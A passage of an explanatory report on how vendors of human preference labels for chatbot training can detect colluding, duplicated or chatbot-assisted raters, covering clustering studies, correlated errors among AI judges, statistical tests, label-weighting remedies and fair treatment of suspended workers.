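The same kind of computation can also be used to protect a minority. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculate the agreement between every pair of annotators on the texts they both labelled, usually as Cohen's kappa. They convert this into a distance and group the annotators with k-means. A search for colluders follows nearly the same steps, although it would normally use eigenvectors and correct for accuracy. Belay and colleagues treat high agreement as a sign of a shared perspective, and they want the final system to learn from each perspective separately.

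The researchers combine each group's labels for a text into a single label. They train a separate model on each group's labels and combine the models' predictions by vote. The number of groups equals the smallest number of labels that any text received, so most datasets have three groups.

The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, with labels for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. In 25 of the datasets, the same few annotators labelled every text, so each annotator counted as a separate group and there was nothing to cluster. On the other 15, the clustered models averaged about 61 out of 100 on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to rare and common labels. Models trained on majority labels averaged about 53, and models that were each trained on one annotator and then voted averaged about 52. Clustering scored highest on nine of the 15.

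The gain may come more from the amount of training data than from annotators' perspectives. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment dataset, one of the 11 annotators supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, too few to train a good model alone. Clustering raised the score on this dataset from 24 to 51, and Belay and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the larger training sets. They also scored every method against the majority's labels. A model that accurately reproduced a minority view would have lost points, so the results don't show how well clustering preserved minority views.

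Their method would also treat a duplicated rater as a perspective. If one person had run three of the accounts, those accounts would have agreed almost perfectly and would probably have ended up in the same group. The mistake would do limited harm here, because the group supplies only one label per text. The same grouping would do much more harm if a vendor took it as evidence of fraud and closed the accounts of honest people who shared an opinion.

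### How many raters use an AI assistant

A rater can paste both answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. Published estimates of AI use come mainly from online surveys, where participants use AI to write text, so they are only a rough guide to how common this is among preference raters.

In a survey of about 800 users of the research platform Prolific, described by Stanford's business school, nearly a third said they had used AI for some of their survey work, and fewer than 10% said they used it very frequently. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzes keystrokes instead of self-reports. It covers 928 participants in three Prolific studies run between May and July 2025, and flags people who pasted text or typed far too few keys for the length of their answers. About 9% had submitted answers that probably came from an AI system or another outside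 source. An analysis covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* was more reassuring about most platforms, but chatbots appeared to have produced 16% of the data from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

These figures are not directly comparable, because someone who uses AI occasionally would count in the first survey but might do the work unaided in any particular study. Rates also depend on the platform and the task's pay.

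The reports from AI training are anecdotal. A contractor on an OpenAI project told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Reviewers on these projects look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and very fast work. Only speed would help if a rater submits just a choice between two answers, and a rater can hide it by waiting before clicking. Keystroke data would not help much either.

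AI use and duplicated accounts may also occur together. In the keystroke study, the suspected participants were more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with someone else, possibly because they were connecting through proxies. If two raters share a location and repeat the same chatbot's mistakes, they could be one person with two accounts or two people who use the same service.

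### How strongly AI judges err together

Researchers have measured how much the errors of language model judges overlap. The results below do not describe human raters' own judgments, but they are relevant to raters who let a chatbot make the whole decision.

The earlier formula for the effective number of labels also works for judges. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $r$ between their errors, they are equivalent to $n/(1 + (n-1)r)$ independent judges.

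*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies as judges on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. The reference answer to each question was the one that most of 100 people chose. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. Dividing the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their error-correlation matrix gave nearly the same answer, 2.16.

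All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. On 1,000 preference comparisons from the RewardBench benchmark, the majority was right 92.7% of the time, but the nine judges were still equivalent to only 1.99 independent ones.

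Kohli's rough comparison with people gave ten human labels an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8. Kohli simulated these labels by drawing each one separately from the distribution of people's answers to the question, so the shortfall is not evidence that people influenced each other. It arises because some questions divided people more than others, which makes errors cluster on the same questions. So an effective number well below the number of raters is not, by itself, a sign of collusion.

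In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges by giving each of five open-weight models two styles of prompt. On 1,133 RewardBench comparisons, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On two other preference datasets, they were equivalent to 3.4 and 2.9.

More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 RewardBench comparisons, but their average error correlation was 0.56, so the three together provide only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies erred together about as often as different Gemini models did, so contractors who use chatbots from different companies could look closely linked without any contact.

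When two raters are equally accurate, the correlation between their errors equals the fraction $h$ of labels they would have to share through copying to agree as often. On a preference dataset about safety, the three frontier models averaged 71% accuracy and had an error correlation of 0.60. Two independent raters with that accuracy would agree on 59% of comparisons, but two with that accuracy and error correlation would agree on about 84%. In the rater graph, raters who submitted these models' choices would therefore resemble a group that copied 60% of its labels.

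A low average correlation among all raters can also hide a smaller group whose errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues changed some reference labels so that judges who favoured answers in a particular position were wrong together. As they increased the share of changed data to 20%, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The judges appeared more independent even as their majority decisions became less accurate. The researchers found similar groups in unmodified data. On RewardBench, removing one cluster of related judges corrected 104 of the majority's 319 wrong decisions. An analyst should therefore look for groups even if the average correlation is low.

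The effective number also depends on what the analyst wants to measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth about two votes when they counted only right and wrong answers. When they measured how well the models reproduced the full spread of human opinion, the models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the dataset.

### Signs that separate copying from shared opinion

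**Identical choices on near-ties.** A near-tie is a comparison on which raters outside the suspected group split about evenly. Two raters with no shared taste have about a one in a million chance of agreeing on all of 20 near-ties. But raters within the group may share a strong preference even when outsiders are evenly split. If a shared taste leads each rater to pick the side it favors 80% of the time, the chance rises to about one in 2,200. At 95%, it is 14%.

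Repeated comparisons provide a better benchmark. Suppose honest raters have stable preferences and waver independently. However similar their tastes are, their expected agreement with each other can't exceed the average of their agreement with themselves:

$$E[a_i(z)\,a_j(z)] \le \frac{E[a_i(z)^2] + E[a_j(z)^2]}{2}$$

Here $z$ identifies a comparison. The left side is the expected mean product of the two raters' labels. The right side is the mean product of a rater's first and second labels when shown the same comparisons twice, averaged over the two raters. If two raters repeat their own choices on 70% of near-ties but match each other on 95%, they are probably using a common source, such as an answer sheet or an AI assistant, rather than just sharing an opinion.

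Raters agreeing with each other more than with their own earlier answers is the most trustworthy evidence in this section that they don't merely share an opinion, because the analyst doesn't need to guess what that opinion is. The test misses raters who copy from a sheet both times, since they are perfectly consistent and their agreement with each other can't exceed that. It can also wrongly flag honest raters if months pass between the two showings, because changes in their instructions or tastes may make them look inconsistent.

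**Shared errors on factual items.** A shared taste for brief answers doesn't explain why two raters both choose an answer with the same false date, but they may have made the mistake independently, since some false answers fool almost everyone. If a confidently stated error misleads 60% of outside raters, two independent raters will both fall for it 36% of the time, compared with 4% for an error that misleads 20%. The analyst should therefore calculate the expected number of shared errors item by item, using the error rates of raters outside the group. Shared errors that few outsiders make are much stronger evidence of collusion or duplication.

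Even then, shared errors suggest a common source, but the raters may never have been in contact. All nine of Kohli's models got 51 of the same questions wrong, which shows how easily separate systems can make the same mistakes. To test whether the common source is an AI assistant, the analyst can run several popular assistants on the same comparisons and check whether the raters' excess agreement disappears after accounting for the assistants' choices. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses a related measure of how much information two sets of labels share after conditioning on labels from a language model. The test is less conclusive if the excess remains, because the raters may have used another model or a different prompt.

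Agreement confined to one topic often indicates skill, but a group promoting a cause would produce the same pattern. Estimating accuracy within the topic helps to separate the two. The mathematicians in the earlier example are right on 95% of mathematics comparisons, so they should agree on 90.5% of them, and their excess agreement disappears once the analyst uses that figure. A group promoting a product would favour it even when the other answer is clearly better. Neither check works well on matters of taste, where no accepted answer exists, and a common set of 100 comparisons may include only a handful on the topic. Concentration in one topic therefore helps the analyst decide where to look next, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

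The analyst can subtract the typical excess agreement of pairs who share both a language and a training batch, then check whether the suspected pair still stands out. This removes the effect of shared instructions and some of the effect of culture. Any excess that remains is more suspicious, but it could still come from something the analyst did not measure, such as a shared religion or favourite chatbot.

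Subtracting the typical value can also hide real collusion, because people often recruit friends who speak their language and join at the same time. If eight raters in a batch of ten collude, they form 28 of its 45 pairs, so the median pair is a colluding one, and subtracting its excess removes the evidence. It is safer to take the baseline from several other batches with the same trainer and instructions, if the vendor has them.

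### Whether honest agreement should count against raters

One view is that dependent labels contain less information whatever caused the dependence, so an analyst should discount them to avoid false confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly had their ten AI judges compare two sets of answers on 100 prompts. The difference was statistically significant 79% of the time when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but only 52% of the time when they treated each prompt as one observation. Human raters who share a taste can create the same false confidence if a developer counts every label as separate evidence.

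The opposing view is that people who hold the same opinion are still different people, so removing them because they agree would make the data less representative of the population. Belay and colleagues cluster annotators because majority voting already suppresses minority views.

Which view is right depends partly on what the developer is trying to estimate and how the vendor recruited the raters. Suppose two-thirds of the population belongs to a camp that prefers the first answer 90% of the time, and the other third prefers it only 30% of the time. Overall, 70% of choices favour the first answer. Nine raters chosen at random from the population will estimate this with a typical error of about 15 percentage points. The error would be the same if there were no camps, so honest agreement within them doesn't make this estimate less accurate. Nine accounts run by one randomly chosen person would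 give a typical error of 46 points, because they provide only one opinion.

The loss is real if the vendor recruits all nine raters from the smaller camp. Their labels will tend towards 30%, and hiring more people from that camp will not help. Random recruitment can still cause a milder version of the problem when the same few people label everything. If five of the nine raters happen to come from the smaller camp instead of three, the same tilt appears in every comparison that divides the camps, and adding comparisons will not average it out.

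Removing the smaller camp altogether would move the estimate to 90%, which is 20 points too high. So dependence among honest raters justifies recruiting more widely and reporting less certainty, but it's a poor reason to delete anyone's labels.

Some honest agreement should be corrected. Raters who misunderstood the same instruction do not represent a viewpoint that the developer wanted to learn about. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish disagreement due to different perspectives from disagreement due to problems such as poor training, and acknowledge that separating the two needs more work. The vendor can use a pattern of agreement to identify which raters to ask, but may have to read their explanations to find out whether they share a value or a misunderstanding.

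## Confirming a flagged group and deciding what to do with its labels

Most flags can be false when colluders are rare, as the error rates from KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' product survey suggested. Suppose 10 of 200 raters collude, and a search catches 90% of them but also flags 7% of the honest raters, about the same share as in that survey. It would flag nine colluders and about 13 honest raters, so only about four in ten flags would be correct.

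If a stricter alarm level flagged only 1% of honest raters and still caught nine colluders, more than 80% of the raters it flagged would be colluders. But vendors set alarm levels by simulating honest raters who have no shared tastes or training, so the real false-alarm rate could be well above 1%. A flag is therefore a reason to start an inquiry. A vendor that closed all 22 accounts in the first example would punish more honest raters than colluders.

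The search looks for groups, so the 13 honest raters are probably connected to one another. Many of them might come from one training batch, in which case checking the training records could clear most of them at once. It makes sense to investigate each group as a whole before investigating its members one by one.

### Evidence from outside the labels

Patterns in the labels, such as identical choices on near-ties, can strengthen or weaken the suspicion that raters are colluding or duplicated. Evidence from other records is more valuable because shared opinions can't explain it.

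Shared bank details exposed the attacker on ChinaCrowds, and they are probably the best evidence that one person controls several accounts. Suppose two-thirds of colluders share a payment account with another member of their flagged group, but only 3% of honest raters do. Among the 22 flagged raters, about six colluders and 0.4 honest raters would then share one. Finding a shared account would raise the chance that a rater is colluding from 40% to 94%. Finding none would lower it to 19%, which is still too high to clear the rater.

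The main innocent explanation for a flagged group is that its members are related. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) describes a Venezuelan family of data workers. Members of such a family might share an internet connection, a computer and even a bank account while judging every comparison separately. Their shared address and bank account would then have the same cause, so the analyst shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

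Separate payment and login records don't prove that different people are using the accounts. If one tasker rented five accounts in the market that AlgorithmWatch investigated, the pay would go to five owners, and residential proxies could make the logins appear to come from five homes.

Comparing payment records intrudes fairly little on workers' privacy because the vendor already holds those records. According to AlgorithmWatch, Outlier's workers supply their name, address, phone number, identity document and tax information when they sign up, and most receive their pay through PayPal. Monitoring workers' computer activity is much more intrusive. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) describes a French complaint alleging that software on Outlier logged cursor movements and keyboard input. The filings refer to as many as 19 trackers. The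 privacy group noyb also objects, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, that people must undergo biometric verification to earn money. Scale AI calls the allegations unfounded and says it uses its tools for purposes such as verifying identity, preventing fraud and paying people accurately. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when they became public in October 2026.

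*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends using information such as when raters work and how long they take. In a flagged group, if one account repeatedly submits the same choices as another a minute or two after it, its owner may be copying. One person may be switching between two accounts if they are never active at the same time.

The second pattern needs a lot of data. Suppose two independent raters each work in 20 of the same 100 hours, chosen at random. They would overlap in four hours on average, with about a 1 in 150 chance of never overlapping. The 22 flagged raters form 231 pairs, so we would expect one or two to show this pattern by chance. If each rater works in 40 of 200 hours, the chance for a given pair falls below 1 in 20,000. But real people don't choose their hours at random. Raters in distant time zones may seldom overlap, and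 the same is true of two relatives who take turns on one computer.

The vendor needs only the time of each submission for these checks, and most platforms probably store it already.

If a project asks raters to explain their choices, their written reasons can help confirm a flagged group. Two people working independently can easily both write that an answer is "more accurate", but they are unlikely to misspell the same name in the same way on several comparisons. Raters take much of their vocabulary from the prompt and the answers, so the analyst should compare the group's reasons with those that outside raters wrote about the same comparisons.

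Near-identical reasons suggest a common source, which could be another rater, a template from a trainer or an AI assistant. Different reasons are weak evidence of independence, since a chatbot can reword an explanation several times in a few seconds. Comparing reasons poses little privacy risk if the analyst looks only at work submitted to one project. The risk grows if vendors pool their records to match people by writing style, because this could link accounts that honest people had good reasons to keep separate.

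### Giving the group fresh comparisons

The vendor can also test the group directly by giving its members new comparisons to judge separately. Suppose five accounts are each right 70% of the time and agreed on 79% of their past comparisons, the rate expected if they copied half their labels. The vendor gives all five the same 80 new comparisons. They label 40 mixed into their ordinary work and the other 40 in a session they all attend at the same time, with too little time per comparison to consult one another.

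If everyone judges independently, the average agreement across the ten pairs should be about 58%, typically within about three points. A group that still copies half its labels would average 79%, so 40 comparisons are enough to distinguish copying from independent judging.

| Agreement in ordinary work | Agreement in the session | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | About 58% | Copying, or one person behind several accounts |
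| High | High | Shared taste or training, or an AI assistant that the session did not block |
| About 58% | About 58% | The original flag was luck, or the group has stopped |

The ordinary half is essential. The search flagged this group because its members agreed unusually often, and if that was partly luck, they will agree less on any new comparisons. Without the ordinary half, the vendor could mistake this drop for proof that the session stopped them from copying.

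A person with five accounts could ask four friends to help during the session. But the labels would then come from five people, so agreement would fall, as it would if five copiers had to work alone. A group that promotes a cause is harder to catch, because its members may have memorised which answers to favour. If so, they would still agree in the session and look like people who share an opinion.

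The test uses 400 labels, which would cost $200 at the 50 cents per label that Ghafouri and colleagues assume in a cost example. It requires no webcam or screen recording. The main burden on raters is working at a fixed time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* notes that this work particularly attracts women who are single parents or care for elderly relatives, because they can fit it around their families. The vendor should therefore offer several session times, pay for all 80 comparisons, and not treat a missed session as an admission of cheating.

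### Four ways to treat the labels

If the evidence confirms that a group's labels reflect one judgement, the developer can count the group as one rater, give each account a fraction of a vote, have other people relabel the comparisons, or remove the group's labels.

Fractional votes are easy to add to reward-model training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers the first answer depends on its lead, $\Delta = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$, the difference between the two answers' scores. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each recorded choice, added up over all labels. With a weight $w_i$ on each label, it becomes

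$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_i \Delta_i}}$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if the rater chose the first answer and -1 if the rater chose the second. A label with weight 0.25 has a quarter of the usual influence. For a single comparison, the loss is lowest when

$$\Delta = \ln \frac{W_1}{W_2}$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the total weights of the labels for the first and second answers.

In the earlier example of six people, one dissenter with four accounts changed the result from 4–2 to 4–5. Weighting each of those accounts by 1/4 restores the original count and brings the lead from -0.22 back to 0.69.

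The vendor may be wrong about the group, though. If the four accounts belong to four honest people, the recorded count of four to five is correct, and reducing their weights distorts it. The table shows how far the fitted lead would be from the lead with one vote per person in each case:

| Treatment of the four accounts | Fitted lead | Error if one person runs all four | Error if they are four people |
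|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | -0.22 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Weight of 0.7 each | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Weight of 1/4 each | 0.69 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Remove all four | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

While the inquiry continues, an unconfirmed group with a 40% chance of being one person gets a weight of 0.7, which is the average of a full vote with 60% probability and a quarter vote with 40% probability. This weight is never exactly right, but it avoids the largest errors.

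Removal is worse than a weight of 1/4 in both cases, because it discards a person's real opinion. Removal is the right choice when the labels contain no honest judgement, for example if the person behind the accounts clicked at random or sold their votes to a company.

Counting the group as one rater gives the same result as weighting each of its $k$ members by $1/k$ when they all agree, but not when they disagree. If three accounts choose the first answer and one chooses the second, a single rater who takes the majority's side casts one full vote for the first answer. Fractional votes of $1/4$ each give the first answer 0.75 and the second 0.25. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' correction for product ratings averages the members' scores, so it is closer to fractional votes. Fractional votes are safer when members copy only some of their labels, because they preserve some of the remaining disagreement.

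Partial copiers also deserve more than one vote between them. If members share a fraction $h$ of their labels, a weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (k-1)h}$$

makes the group's total weight equal to its effective number of raters. Four accounts that share half their labels would get 0.4 each, or 1.6 votes in total.

The right value of $k$ depends on how the developer assigned the work. When several raters label each comparison, $k$ should be the number of the group's accounts that labelled that comparison. If only two of a group's ten accounts labelled it, weighting each label by 1/10 would give the person behind them only a fifth of a vote.

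When each comparison has only one label, a person with ten accounts never votes twice on the same comparison, but their taste still affects ten times as many prompts as an ordinary rater's. Reducing the weight of each of their labels to 1/10 would fix this imbalance, but those prompts would then contribute very little to training. Relabelling is often better. If the ten accounts each labelled 500 comparisons, new labels for all 5,000 would cost $2,500 at 50 cents each.

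Relabelling is also the most robust remedy when the vendor can't establish what happened, because the new labels don't depend on whether the group cheated. If each comparison has several labels, the developer can save money by relabelling only the comparisons where the group's votes decided the majority label. The new raters should come from the same population as the original ones, because if the flagged raters were honest members of a minority, replacing them with people from the majority would remove their views, as deleting the labels would.

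There is little evidence on how rater weights affect a finished model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving inconsistent raters less weight in the loss but leave open how this affects reward models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports gains on two preference datasets from a training method that accounts for estimated rater reliability. One of the datasets, HelpSteer2, was released without rater identities, so the researchers used each label's index number in place of a rater ID, which can't reveal a group. Reliability weights also wouldn't reduce the influence of a careful person with four accounts.

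### What filtering does to the data

Two studies show how removing raters can change a dataset in unintended ways. Neither tested a search for colluders, but both are relevant to a vendor considering whether to delete a flagged group.

Fleisig and colleagues wanted to know whether common spam filters remove spammers or people with unusual opinions. They considered 22 datasets and found only two that kept the spammers' answers and had enough answers per question. In the first, 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset's creators had labelled 19 of the people as spammers. In the second, 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 labelled as spammers, answered a survey about their experiences of crowd work.

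The researchers scored every rater with three methods. The first was the rater's average Cohen's kappa with everyone else. The second, CrowdTruth, also rewards agreement but allows for ambiguous questions. The third, MACE, estimates how often each rater gives the true answer and how often they answer without regard to it. The researchers then removed the lowest-scoring raters, a few at a time, and compared the remaining answers with those of the non-spammers.

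On the survey, none of the filters classified raters more accurately than labeling none of them spammers, which would be right about 81% of the time. On the safety data, kappa and MACE beat that baseline only if they removed fewer than about 10% of raters, and accuracy peaked when they removed 2–4%. Removing more than about 5% moved the average answers further from those of the genuine raters. The filters also generally reduced the variety of opinion, and CrowdTruth reduced it fastest.

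The filters did badly partly because they target the wrong behaviour. Most of the spammers were hard to distinguish from other raters, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. In simulations, all three methods worked well against spammers who answered at random, but kappa and CrowdTruth failed against spammers who always gave the most common answer, because those spammers agreed with many honest raters.

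A search for colluders would have the opposite bias, since it flags people for agreeing too much. The 5% limit therefore doesn't carry over directly, but it is still a reason for caution, because removing all 22 flagged raters in the opening example would delete 11% of the workforce. The study also suggests another way a group could be flagged without colluding. Two spammers who each answer "No" to everything will agree perfectly even if they have never met. In preference data, shuffling the order of the answers separately for each rater largely prevents this.

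Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that even the spammer labels in this study could be wrong in some cases. The datasets' creators based them on manual checks, attention tests and other records. A vendor has the same problem when it uses past suspensions to test a new detector. If some suspended raters were honest, the test will score the detector as correct for flagging them.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation within random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

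Filtering out the raters with high ratios produced the reversals mentioned earlier, on 18.6% of prompts, because the filter also favored stricter raters. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points higher than the other half's. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, using only the consistent half changed the majority label on 17 prompts compared with using everyone, and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

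The stricter labels may not be better. A rater who carefully separates harmless questions about self-harm from dangerous ones could have a higher ratio than one who rates the whole theme as harmful, so the filter might remove some of the most discerning raters along with the careless ones.

Before deleting a flagged group's labels, the developer should check how the deletion would change the data. The analyst can remove the group temporarily, count how many majority labels change, and see whether the changes favour a particular kind of answer. Removing any raters will flip some close results, so the analyst should repeat the exercise with random sets of raters who contributed the same number of labels. If removing the group flips 6% of majorities and removing random sets flips 5%, removal would do little to the overall result. If removing the group flips 15%, mostly towards stricter answers,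 the decision is partly a choice about what the chatbot will learn, so someone responsible for the chatbot's behaviour should make it, rather than the fraud team alone.

### Notice, a chance to answer, and pay

A wrong decision takes away a rater's income as well as their influence over the data. One worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had compared pairs of AI answers for Outlier for about five hours a day over three days. Outlier hadn't paid the first $5 after a week, but the worker carried on and earned about $20 to $30. Outlier then emailed to say that the worker had breached its policy and that it had suspended the account. The worker asked about the decision, got no proper response, and was paid nothing. Outlier replied to the reporters but did not answer their specific questions.

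Outlier's mass suspension of Nigerian freelancers' accounts in 2026 locked out long-standing annotators as well as newcomers, according to Ukoh. Many in both groups had evaded its location limits, but living in the wrong country doesn't mean that their earlier judgements were careless or copied. Data workers in the United States have similar worries. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists loss of access to work and unclear evaluation metrics among their problems.

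These reports show how suspension can work, but not how often platforms suspend honest people. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it promptly investigates accounts flagged for suspicious activity and deactivates them as necessary. Its statement gave no details of any appeal process.

A fair process would begin by telling the rater which project and dates are in question and what the concern is, for example that their choices match those of other accounts unusually often. The rater could then explain that they live with another rater, attended the same training or used an AI assistant. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a qualitative review before excluding inconsistent raters. A review is at least as well justified for groups suspected of collusion, because the labels may not show an innocent reason for the agreement. Ideally, someone other than the analyst who raised the flag would do the review.

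The vendor can keep the alarm level and the names of the other accounts secret, because an honest rater doesn't need them to give a useful answer. The main argument against more detailed notices is that they teach cheats what to avoid. The man who told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts also said that he hadn't figured out what was giving them away, so a vendor that explained its exact tests would make his work easier.

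During the inquiry, the vendor can stop giving the group's members the same comparisons and let them continue with other work. This protects the data nearly as well as suspension, without cutting off anyone's income. Suspension is easier to justify when evidence of a stolen identity is strong or the accounts have access to confidential material.

Pay is harder to settle, because someone who submits one judgement from four accounts has charged for it four times. Once a vendor has confirmed the duplication, it could reasonably refuse to pay for the three copies. Withholding pay because of a flag alone is much harder to defend. If each of the 22 flagged raters were owed $30, paying them all would cost $660, of which $270 would go to the nine colluders. Paying none of them would save that $270 but would also withhold $390 from 13 people who had done the work.

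If the inquiry clears a rater, the vendor should reopen the account and tell the developer to restore the weight of that rater's labels. Otherwise, the rater would return to work while their earlier labels still counted for less in training the reward model.
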